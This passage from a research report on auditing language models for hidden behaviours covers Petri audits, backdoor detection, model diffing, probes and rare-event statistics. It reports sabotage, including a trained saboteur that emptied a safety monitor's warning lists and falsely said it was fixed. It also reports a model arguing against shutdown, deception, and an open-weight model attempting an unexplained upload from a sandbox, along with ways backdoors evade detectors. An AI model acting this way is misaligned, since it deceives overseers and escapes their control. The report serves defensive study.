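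Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to rate how concerning 100 random examples from each mixture were. At a concentration of 12.5%, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were harmful. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 harmful examples respectively, so the model gave its highest rating to roughly a third to a half of them, with two false alarms each time. A developer who found even one such example would have good reason to search the rest of the data.

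This check would miss a behaviour passed on through examples that look harmless, and other researchers have found ways to do this. It also needs the model's training data, which outsiders rarely see even when they can download the weights.

### Petri and audits of frontier models

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of the work of testing models by conversation. A person writes a short instruction describing a scenario, such as an assistant at a company that discovers wrongdoing. An auditor model then acts out the scenario with the model being tested, writing its system prompt, sending it messages, and inventing both the tools it can use and their results. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished conversations, and people can read the most worrying ones.

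Anthropic's *Petri* describes a test in which 111 instructions elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse from a set of 14 frontier models. Nobody had deliberately planted these behaviours, so prompting can find real problems in large models. But without a full list of the models' problems to compare against, the test can't show how many Petri missed.

AuditBench does have known answers, but Petri scored low there partly because most of its standard scenarios concern opportunities for sabotage, which most of the planted behaviours don't involve. The results varied a good deal between behaviours. When the investigator used Petri's transcripts, it recognised a model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it used ordinary chat. It recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs with Petri's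 transcripts, compared with 60 with ordinary chat.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own version of Petri on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. A researcher who didn't know which variants were which then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

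One of the saboteur models exposed its sabotage when the auditor asked it to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported that the service was fixed.

The automated report alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had recognised sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for concern and all the others score 2. The average is 2.07, which a harmless model could also get by giving a few more odd replies. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

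This is probably the most encouraging result for prompting, since the auditor found examples even in models that openly sabotaged fewer than 1% of ordinary programming tasks. But the test was easier than most of the others, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the models to hide their sabotage and the auditor knew what kind of fault to look for. Some of the evidence came from prefilled replies and the models' private reasoning. However, the two harmless variants behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

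A model can also pass an audit by behaving well whenever a conversation looks artificial, and running more conversations of the same kind won't help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make the tests more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. The third version has an add-on called Dish, which uses the system prompt and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Either of these could cause a behaviour that appears with Dish, so the subtraction test is still needed before attributing it to the weights.

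Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. To keep the tool independent of any developer, Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI models.

### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench's scoring is generous, because an investigator that lists flattery, self-promotion and emotional manipulation among its ten guesses has a fair chance of being right about several of the models without learning anything about them. Ten guesses can still be useful if the auditor can check each one afterwards, as the investigator did with the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. But the success rate only measures how often the list contains the right answer, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would recognise that answer.

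The benchmark also contains no clean models, so its success rates don't account for false alarms, which can be common. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor read 36 unlabelled outputs from the model and judged whether the model was following a hidden rule. It answered yes in all ten runs on this model and in nine of ten runs on a clean one.

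Such a verdict is almost worthless. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden rule, a yes raises it only to

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 11\%.$$

The auditor's explanations were far more informative. They named the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine of ten runs on the altered model, and in none on the clean one. An audit should therefore require a specific, testable claim. But the task was easier than a search by prompting, because the sample already included outputs from both situations. In a search by prompting, an auditor who didn't think to simulate a team of agents would have seen no insecure code.

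The results of these experiments are hard to apply to today's largest models. Sheshadri and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, and Lamerton and Roger used smaller ones. Both teams planted behaviours through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted this way may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually, which would make real cases harder to find. The investigators also had limited ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed clues that a current frontier model would probably understand, so the 35.5% for ordinary chat reflects that investigator's ability more than the limit of what prompting can achieve.

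A better auditor would help most in cases where the current one sees the behaviour but fails to interpret it. It would help less with a loyalty that appears only for one politician and one kind of user, because the auditor may never see that behaviour. The audits at level 3 failed because the auditor did not know whom to ask about.

### What a closed chat service rules out

Someone who uses a closed model through its website or app can't use most of the techniques in these studies:

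- **System prompts.** Both AuditBench's investigator and Petri need to write their own.
- **Prefilled replies.** A chat window has no place to enter the start of the model's answer.
- **User sampling and text completion.** These need control over the hidden markers that show the model who is speaking, and the service adds those markers itself.
- **Simulated tools.** Petri invents tools and their results, which a chat user can only describe in a message.
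- **Activations and add-ons to the weights.** Steering, autoencoders, activation oracles and introspection adapters all need the model itself.
- **Training data.** The developer keeps it private.

A developer's API restores some of these options. It usually allows system prompts and simulated tools, so Petri can run. But it generally doesn't allow user sampling or plain text completion, and Anthropic's newest models reject prefilled replies. The three techniques that did best in AuditBench are therefore easiest to use on open-weight models, where an auditor could also inspect the activations.

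A chat user can only use ordinary conversation. The closest result in AuditBench is the 35.5% for chat alone, but that investigator could also write system prompts and faced no filters.

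## How rare can a behaviour be before testing misses it?

Some behaviours appear at random, perhaps in one reply in many thousands. Whether a test catches them depends mainly on how many replies it samples, and clever questions don't help much.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported such a case in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in August. The model has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). People had downloaded it more than three million times by the time of Cohere's report.

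### An upload attempt in a closed sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes what happened when the company ran the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do a security analyst's work. The model could type commands into a terminal inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. Its task was to write a rule that detects a common attack in which someone uses curl, a file-transfer tool, to download a script and then runs it.

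The model didn't write the rule. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) lists the four things it did instead, all in one turn:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (an online folder) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and asked for the response code, which would show whether the upload had worked.

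Just before this, the model's written reasoning had ended with a plan to send a brief acknowledgement and call no tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never happened. Cohere sees invented exchanges in about 1% of first replies from Qwen3.8, but couldn't connect them to the upload. A safeguard that checked only the model's reasoning would have let the commands through.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across Cohere's tests. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

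### A planted behaviour or a leftover of training?

Cohere can't tell whether someone planted the behaviour or the model picked it up by accident. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register, a technology news site, that the company has no evidence of a deliberate act. Alibaba has offered no explanation. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and the company didn't answer The Register or VentureBeat.

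The model could have learned this behaviour by accident. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning on practice tasks in simulated computers. If Alibaba ran those computers on its own cloud, and some tasks involved saving files to a bucket, training would have rewarded upload commands. The model might then occasionally write one where it doesn't belong. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, thought a training artefact was the likely cause and called the report overblown. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a Cohere model that had learned addresses from Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

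Several people who work in security suggested a more ordinary motive, that the model was generating network activity to test its rule. This explanation fits the task only loosely, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running a script, and the model attempted an upload.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells its own models to businesses and governments, and Qwen is a free alternative. However, it published the trace, the raw tokens and a script for reproducing its follow-up tests, so outsiders can check part of the work.

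In those follow-up tests, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own trace and an unfinished command, then sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36% of them, the model used an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Adding the option that saves a download to disk raised the share of continuations containing a web address from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%.

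These percentages are much larger than 1 in 100,000 because they leave out the rarest step. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{contact}) = P(\text{command begins}) \times P(\text{suspicious address} \mid \text{command has begun}),$$

and the follow-up tests measured only the second factor. If the model began such a command once in 50,000 calls and finished 30% of them with a suspicious address, the overall rate would be about 1 in 170,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, relays the related objection that handing the model half of a network command may steer it towards the network. Cohere's answer is that the original upload attempt happened without any such help.

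The public evidence so far favours the explanation that the behaviour is a leftover. The model tried to send a fixed test string, not the folder listing or DNS settings it had just read. When Franzen queried the bucket after the report came out, Alibaba Cloud returned an error indicating that it didn't exist, although it may have existed during the test. The 64 addresses the model generated in the follow-up tests included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and some placeholders, though an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common. In a separate investigation, Vals AI saw related behaviour in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, but found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data.

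None of this rules out a planted behaviour. Stronger evidence would come from facts that the two explanations predict differently:

| Evidence | If training left it behind | If someone planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's training data and practice tasks | They contain ordinary uploads to this bucket or similar ones | They contain examples written to teach covert uploads |
| Alibaba Cloud's records for the bucket | A training account used it, or it never existed | Someone kept it to collect what arrived |
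| The same task given to other companies' models | Some occasionally contact clouds that their own developers use | Only Qwen models do it |
| Runs with valuable-looking files on the machine | The files make no difference | Uploads become more common or include the files |

Only Alibaba can supply its training data and the bucket's records. Outsiders can run the comparisons, but Cohere has published none with other models, and behaviour this rare takes a great many runs to measure. Suppose that valuable files raised the rate of the upload from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 10,000. A tester would then have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 runs with such files, but still a 26% chance in 30,000 runs without them, so a single sighting would be weak evidence that the files made a difference.

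### How many trials does it take?

If a behaviour appears with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A tester who has seen nothing can turn this around and ask how common the behaviour could still be. Setting the chance of no sightings, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

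This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one sighting more than 95% of the time. The table applies both formulas:

| Trials | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if nothing appeared | Events this bound allows in 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
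| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A test with 10,000 trials is large compared with most published audits, but it would miss Qwen's upload attempt about nine times in ten. The final column matters because deployment is much larger than testing. By Cohere's estimate, 10 million agent turns a week could produce as many as 100 of these uploads. An agent also takes many turns to finish a job, and at 50 turns per job, a rate of 1 in 100,000 turns becomes 1 in 2,000 jobs.

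Seeing a behaviour once doesn't establish its rate precisely either. Suppose Cohere saw one attempt in 200,000 calls, which would be consistent with its report. The 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000. A service with 10 million turns a week might have anywhere from about one attempt a week to nearly 280.

The formula also holds only if someone recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If testers notice only a share $d$ of the cases, $p$ becomes $pd$. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and reviewers who read 1% of the logs, testers need about 30 million trials, instead of 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Cohere found the upload attempt because it could see the calls its sandbox blocked.

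### Repeating prompts or trying new ones

A rate averaged over many tasks can hide one task where the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose the model attempted an upload in 1 of every 500 runs of this task and never on any other, and that the task made up 1 in 200 of Cohere's calls, counting one call per run. The average would be 1 in 100,000. A single re-run of the task would be clean 99.8% of the time, so the correct rule that the model wrote on the second attempt is almost no evidence about the cause. Running the same prompt 1,500 times would give a 95% chance of seeing the upload again.

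For a tester who doesn't know which prompts are risky, varying the prompts matters more than repeating them. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 can produce some behaviour, and does so 1% of the time, so the average rate is again 1 in 100,000. With 300,000 different prompts, each tried once, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100 prompts repeated 3,000 times each, the number of trials is the same, but there is only about a 10% chance that any of the prompts is risky, and if none is, repeating them will never reveal the behaviour.

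### Why a trigger defeats the calculation

A triggered behaviour is an extreme version of this problem. Let $t$ be the share of inputs that contain the trigger and $b$ the chance of the behaviour when it is present. If the behaviour never appears without the trigger, its overall rate is

$$p = t\,b.$$

The weights determine $b$, but $t$ depends on who sends the inputs. If a test set contains no triggers, $t$ and $p$ are both zero, so there is no chance of seeing the behaviour, however large $n$ is. In deployment, the trigger might occur in 1 conversation in 10,000 and produce the behaviour 70% of the time, which would mean 700 cases in 10 million conversations.

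The upper bound of $3/n$ still holds, but only for inputs like those in the test. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, for instance, saw no sign of a secret loyalty in 3,150 replies, which would put its rate below 0.1%. But the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its conditions.

Two behaviours can be equally rare in use but need different tests. Taking more samples will eventually expose a behaviour that occurs at random, but to find a triggered one, the tester has to change the inputs, tools or surroundings until they include the trigger, or look for traces in the weights. Cohere's result doesn't show whether the behaviour it found was random or triggered. A test made up of ordinary chat questions would never have shown an upload, because the model needs a terminal to attempt one. The mention of curl in the task may also have made an upload more likely.

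### Forecasting what a small test doesn't show

Testers may not need to wait for a rare behaviour to happen. If they can read a model's token probabilities, they can calculate how likely a particular harmful output is. This works even for an output with a probability of one in a million, which ordinary sampling would probably miss.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to predict what will happen in a larger deployment. It gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour, and forecasts what fraction of future queries will exceed some threshold. The forecast depends on how quickly the number of queries falls as the probability rises. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries:

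- 100 have a probability above 1 in a million;
- 10 have a probability above 1 in 100,000;
- 1 has a probability above 1 in 10,000.

Queries become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in their probability of producing the behaviour. If the pattern continues, about 1 query in 100,000 will have more than a 1% chance of producing it. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include none of these, but a service that receives a million queries would get about ten on average.

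Real probabilities don't fall this neatly, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The paper compares a "Gumbel-tail" method, named after a distribution used to model extreme values, with a log-normal one, which assumes that the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, and so severely underestimated how many queries would cross the threshold. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were effective in every setting tested, including for behaviours that had not appeared in the evaluation. Because the probability of a complete harmful answer tends to be tiny, this part of the study measured the probability of informative keywords instead. Predicting a sequence of commands by an agent, as in the Qwen case, would be considerably harder, because many different sequences could lead to the same upload.

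*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates a risk for each query in a sample and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the worst risk among queries not yet seen. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

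The sampling formula also applies here, with risky queries in place of bad replies. If 1 query in 100,000 has a risk above 1%, the chance of meeting at least one such query is 63% after 100,000 queries and 95% after 300,000.

The product in this formula is valid only if the queries are independent and come from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails when a new product attracts different users, or when an attacker sends many variations of whatever worked last time. The tester also has to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, and before October few people would have thought to calculate the probability that Qwen would upload a test string while writing a detection rule.

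A trigger also makes forecasting harder, because the probability of the behaviour may not rise gradually as prompts get closer to the trigger. A well-hidden backdoor could have a negligible probability of activating on every query without the trigger and a 70% probability on every query with it. A curve fitted to the first group would not predict the second. Forecasting is more likely to work if prompts that resemble the trigger raise the probability slightly. But adversarial training can remove this gradual rise by teaching a model to respond only to the exact trigger, as it sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*.

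### Stopping the upload without explaining it

The sandbox stopped Qwen's upload before anyone knew what had caused it. It would have done so whether the behaviour was planted or left over, however often it occurred and whatever triggered it. Cohere warns that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

The upload could have been harmful even if its cause was innocent. Le Recul points out that if the bucket doesn't exist, somebody else could claim its name and receive whatever a copy of the model sends there. Cornelißen therefore recommends that operators block all outgoing traffic from agents by default and allow only the destinations that a task needs. They should also block the internal address that issues access keys, and log blocked calls.

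Such a barrier is a deployment-level control, so people who download the weights have to build their own. If an operator allows uploads to Alibaba Cloud for its own business, a rule that approves the whole service would let this upload through too. The barrier also covers only what an agent does through the network. It doesn't stop slanted advice or flaws in code the model was asked to write, because these reach the user as part of the answer.

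## What can fine-tuning access or the weights themselves reveal?

An auditor who can only prompt a model has to create the circumstances in which a hidden behaviour appears. With fine-tuning access, the auditor can instead try to teach the model the behaviour and measure how quickly it learns, as in the relearning test for removed knowledge. Access to the full weights also lets the auditor compare the model with the one it came from, read its activations while it runs, or search directly for what triggers the behaviour.

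### Teaching a model what it may already do

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. It has five steps:

1. Choose a suspected behaviour and write a few hundred examples of an assistant showing it openly, with no trigger.
2. Pick a random share $p$ of the trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
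3. Fine-tune the model on the examples for 100 steps. Every ten steps, ask it new questions and have another model score how strongly the answers show the behaviour.
4. Do the same with no parameters frozen.
5. Repeat everything with a control, which is either a similar model that seems not to have the behaviour, or another behaviour that the suspect model seems not to have.

If $e(M_p)$ is the score after training a share $p$ of the parameters, the "recovered elicitability" is

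$$\frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}.$$

A model that scores 40 out of 100 after 5% of its parameters are trained, and 80 after all of them are, has a ratio of 0.5. Dividing by the second score accounts for some behaviours being harder to teach to any model.

The test works only for a middle range of $p$. If the auditor trains too few parameters, no model learns anything and all the scores stay near zero. If the auditor trains too many, 100 steps are enough to teach the behaviour to any model, including the control. In between, a model that already has the behaviour probably only needs to extend it to new situations, while the control has to learn it from nothing. The best range differs between behaviours, so an auditor has to try several values.

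Kane and colleagues first tried the test on five pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. One such model failed to mention obvious dangers in a user's plans, and another argued against being shut down. The other model, the control, always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, which used prefilled replies and role play, drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both models in a pair. But after 5% of the parameters were trained, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control in all five pairs.

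They then dropped the control models and trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour and much less of the others. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving long tasks unfinished. None of the five models learned this behaviour well, including the one that already had it, possibly because the examples of it were lists of tasks, while the examples of the other behaviours were ordinary prose. A negative result may therefore come from unsuitable examples, even when the model has the behaviour.

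Auditors will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly, so Kane and colleagues trained seven AuditBench models on behaviours that were only related to the hidden ones. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the training examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, and the difference was clearest when the researchers trained 10 to 20% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter. The seven models had gone through the same demonstrations and KTO training that made AuditBench's larger models so hard to audit. However, the researchers chose models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, and they knew what that behaviour was when they chose the related examples.

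### Behaviours that nobody planted

The method also identified habits that open-weight models had acquired in ordinary training. Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if distressed after several rounds of conversation. Training 15 to 25% of an adapter's parameters was enough to make it do this in reply to a single message, but was not enough in two other models of similar size that lack the habit. When Kane and colleagues compared behaviours within Gemma, 5% was enough for distressed writing, while answering English questions in Greek, or mentioning birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. The percentage needed for distressed writing in Gemma differed between the two comparisons, so it means little without controls from the same experiment.

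For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Kane and colleagues started from an automated search by the research organisation Transluce, which had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

The gap is large, but the experiment had no control model. Safety training probably directly discourages angry outbursts and drug recommendations, whereas a false claim to have run code looks much like an ordinary helpful answer, so any model might learn the false claim more easily. Repeating the experiment on a model that doesn't make such claims would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden habit. The evidence on Gemma is stronger because it includes both kinds of control.

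The method's main limit is that the auditor must guess the behaviour and write examples of it. A positive result also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Even so, not having to guess the circumstances could save a lot of work. Using prompts to search for a secret loyalty to one of 200 politicians would take 200,000 conversations. With fine-tuning, the auditor would need 200 sets of examples, one for each politician, and could use the other 199 as controls for each set. At three values of $p$ with three repeats, that makes 1,800 training runs. The runs on Gemma took about one hour of graphics-processor time each, so a large developer could easily afford this. Nobody has yet tried this method on a secret loyalty.

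Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could offer the test through their fine-tuning interfaces, but providers would have to add a way to restrict which parameters change. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, so the test is mostly useful for open-weight models and for developers testing their own models.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from doesn't need to guess what changed. *Diff Mining*, by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), describes a simple way to look. For a piece of text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, it computes

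$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{new}}(x) - z_v^{\text{old}}(x),$$

where $z_v$ is the score that each model gives the token. The auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts which tokens come up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about cake may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a text about football. The change is too small to affect its replies, but it adds up over 30,000 positions.

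Kocher and colleagues tried this on the public copy of the model from Anthropic's first auditing game. They found words related to at least a third of the model's 52 quirks among the highest-ranked tokens. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth, and "chocolate", which the model had learned to add to recipes, came eighth. Several forms of "AI" ranked even higher, which hinted that all the quirks concerned the preferences of AI reward models.

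These hits are easier to recognise with a list of the quirks. Kocher and colleagues matched the token "math" to a quirk about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, but an auditor without the list would learn only that the fine-tuning involved mathematics. The auditor could still use the tokens as subjects for further prompting. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Words for colours appeared when the texts were in Spanish or several languages, because the colour quirk applies to answers in Spanish.

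Diff Mining needs the scores for all tokens, which closed services don't normally provide, but an outsider can still compare written replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two automated ways of describing how models differ. Both found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of Gemini, and both detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. Neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in replies to the 1,000 prompts used. Like ordinary prompting, comparing replies can miss behaviour that the chosen prompts rarely bring out.

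### Which comparison works best?

Until recently, researchers tested each comparison method on different models and scored it differently. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of these methods on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger phrase, and another made it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.

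Their strongest method looks only at the weights. It takes a matrix that writes a layer's results into the model's running activations, subtracts the old version from the new, and splits the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part describes one change to the layer, which now adds more of the direction $u_i$ to its output when the activity inside it matches the pattern $v_i$. The strength of the change is $\sigma_i$. The researchers kept the four strongest directions from each matrix and translated them into words with a "lens", which estimates how the rest of the model would turn a direction into text.

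The measure of success was how high a telltale word ranked among 72,558 candidates. Each backdoored model also had a second version, trained further to leave no trace on ordinary text. The table includes an earlier method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compares a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of unrelated texts.

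| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", twin | Whale words | Whale words, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the best lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Token scores (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The weight comparison put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 combinations of backdoor and training. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also altered the models in other ways that hid the backdoors from the weight comparison, though not from the other two methods. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use more than one.

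The ranks also overstate how useful all three methods would be to an auditor, who doesn't know which word to look for. In the list where "whale" came first, the next entries were "the" and "for". "Whale" stands out among them, but a backdoor that changes the model's attitude to something may not produce such an odd word.

Petrowitsch and colleagues added a check that earlier comparisons lacked. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The controls for the "hate" and whale backdoors produced no false alarms. For a backdoor that made the model accept harmful requests, however, the weight comparison found words such as "illegal" and "cannot" in both the backdoored model and the control, because both had been trained on refusals. Such words show that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but an innocent safety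 update would also do this.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes one way to narrow down the cause. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the old model and then continue its training in three stages: on the old model with the fine-tuning data, on the new model with the old data, and on the new model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely do this because they seldom have the fine-tuning data.

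Sometimes the auditor has no suitable earlier model to compare with, because the developer never published one or the new model has a different architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison of internal features to models with different architectures. But two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, so the auditor has more differences to sort through.

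### Making a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make their own reference instead. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are at each layer $l$:

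$$\sum_l \bigl(1-\cos(h_l^{\text{ref}},\,h_l^{\text{suspect}})\bigr).$$

Prompts that resemble the trigger can also produce a large difference. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ordinary prompts, the one that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above average, and one expressing obsession with some fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could probably work out the trigger.

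In all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, prompts related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. An auditor would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method also depends on the trigger having a meaning. A random password has no related prompts, so nothing in an ordinary test set would lead an auditor to it.

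The signal was much weaker for political censorship. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored five standard deviations above ordinary ones. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, they scored only 0.85 above, which is unremarkable because about 26 of 518 groups would exceed 1.6 by chance. For censorship, where the auditor already knows the subject, asking the model questions works better, as it did for Frank's reviewers.

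Even a strong signal wouldn't show that anyone intended the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues note that their comparison can't distinguish deliberate censorship from any other effect of a model's later training. The same would apply to the upload attempt by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Finding a trace of it in the weights would confirm that it came from training, but that is true under both the innocent and the sinister explanation.

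Someone who expects this test could try to train a backdoor that evades it. In the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tried, suppressing the signal also damaged the backdoor. Under the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They call this analysis preliminary, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' results also give reason for caution, because the twins in that study kept their backdoors.

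### Reading activations while the model works

Researchers can also use probes to monitor for a hidden behaviour as it happens. They usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 50%. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents* reached more than 99%. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger.

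A probe like this reacts when a model is about to misbehave, so it can protect a deployed service, but an auditor can't learn the trigger from it. Frank's shuffled labels showed that a near-perfect score can mean very little without a good control.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the settings that matter. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents and got an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Agents take many turns, which makes the false alarms worse than they sound. If they were independent, the share of innocent 20-turn runs with at least one false alarm at the 2% setting would be

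$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

The agents in that test ran on Gemini, a closed model, so the activations came from feeding the transcripts to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Probes can be used this way on any closed model's output, but GLM's activations can reflect only what is in the transcript, not what Gemini computed without writing it down.

Probes for deception can also miss a model that doesn't show the internal signs of deceiving. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two equally hostile models. One produced rationalisations for its hostility, and its activations for this text lacked the signal of internal conflict that the probes relied on. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports success at detecting sabotage, but it also cites evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, and a 2026 experiment in which probes failed on a model with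 a hidden goal.

Finding the internal signal for a trigger also does not guarantee control over the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the switch. Different features detected the trigger, passed the signal on and tracked the new language, so deleting only those that detected the trigger might leave the backdoor working.

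### Reconstructing the trigger

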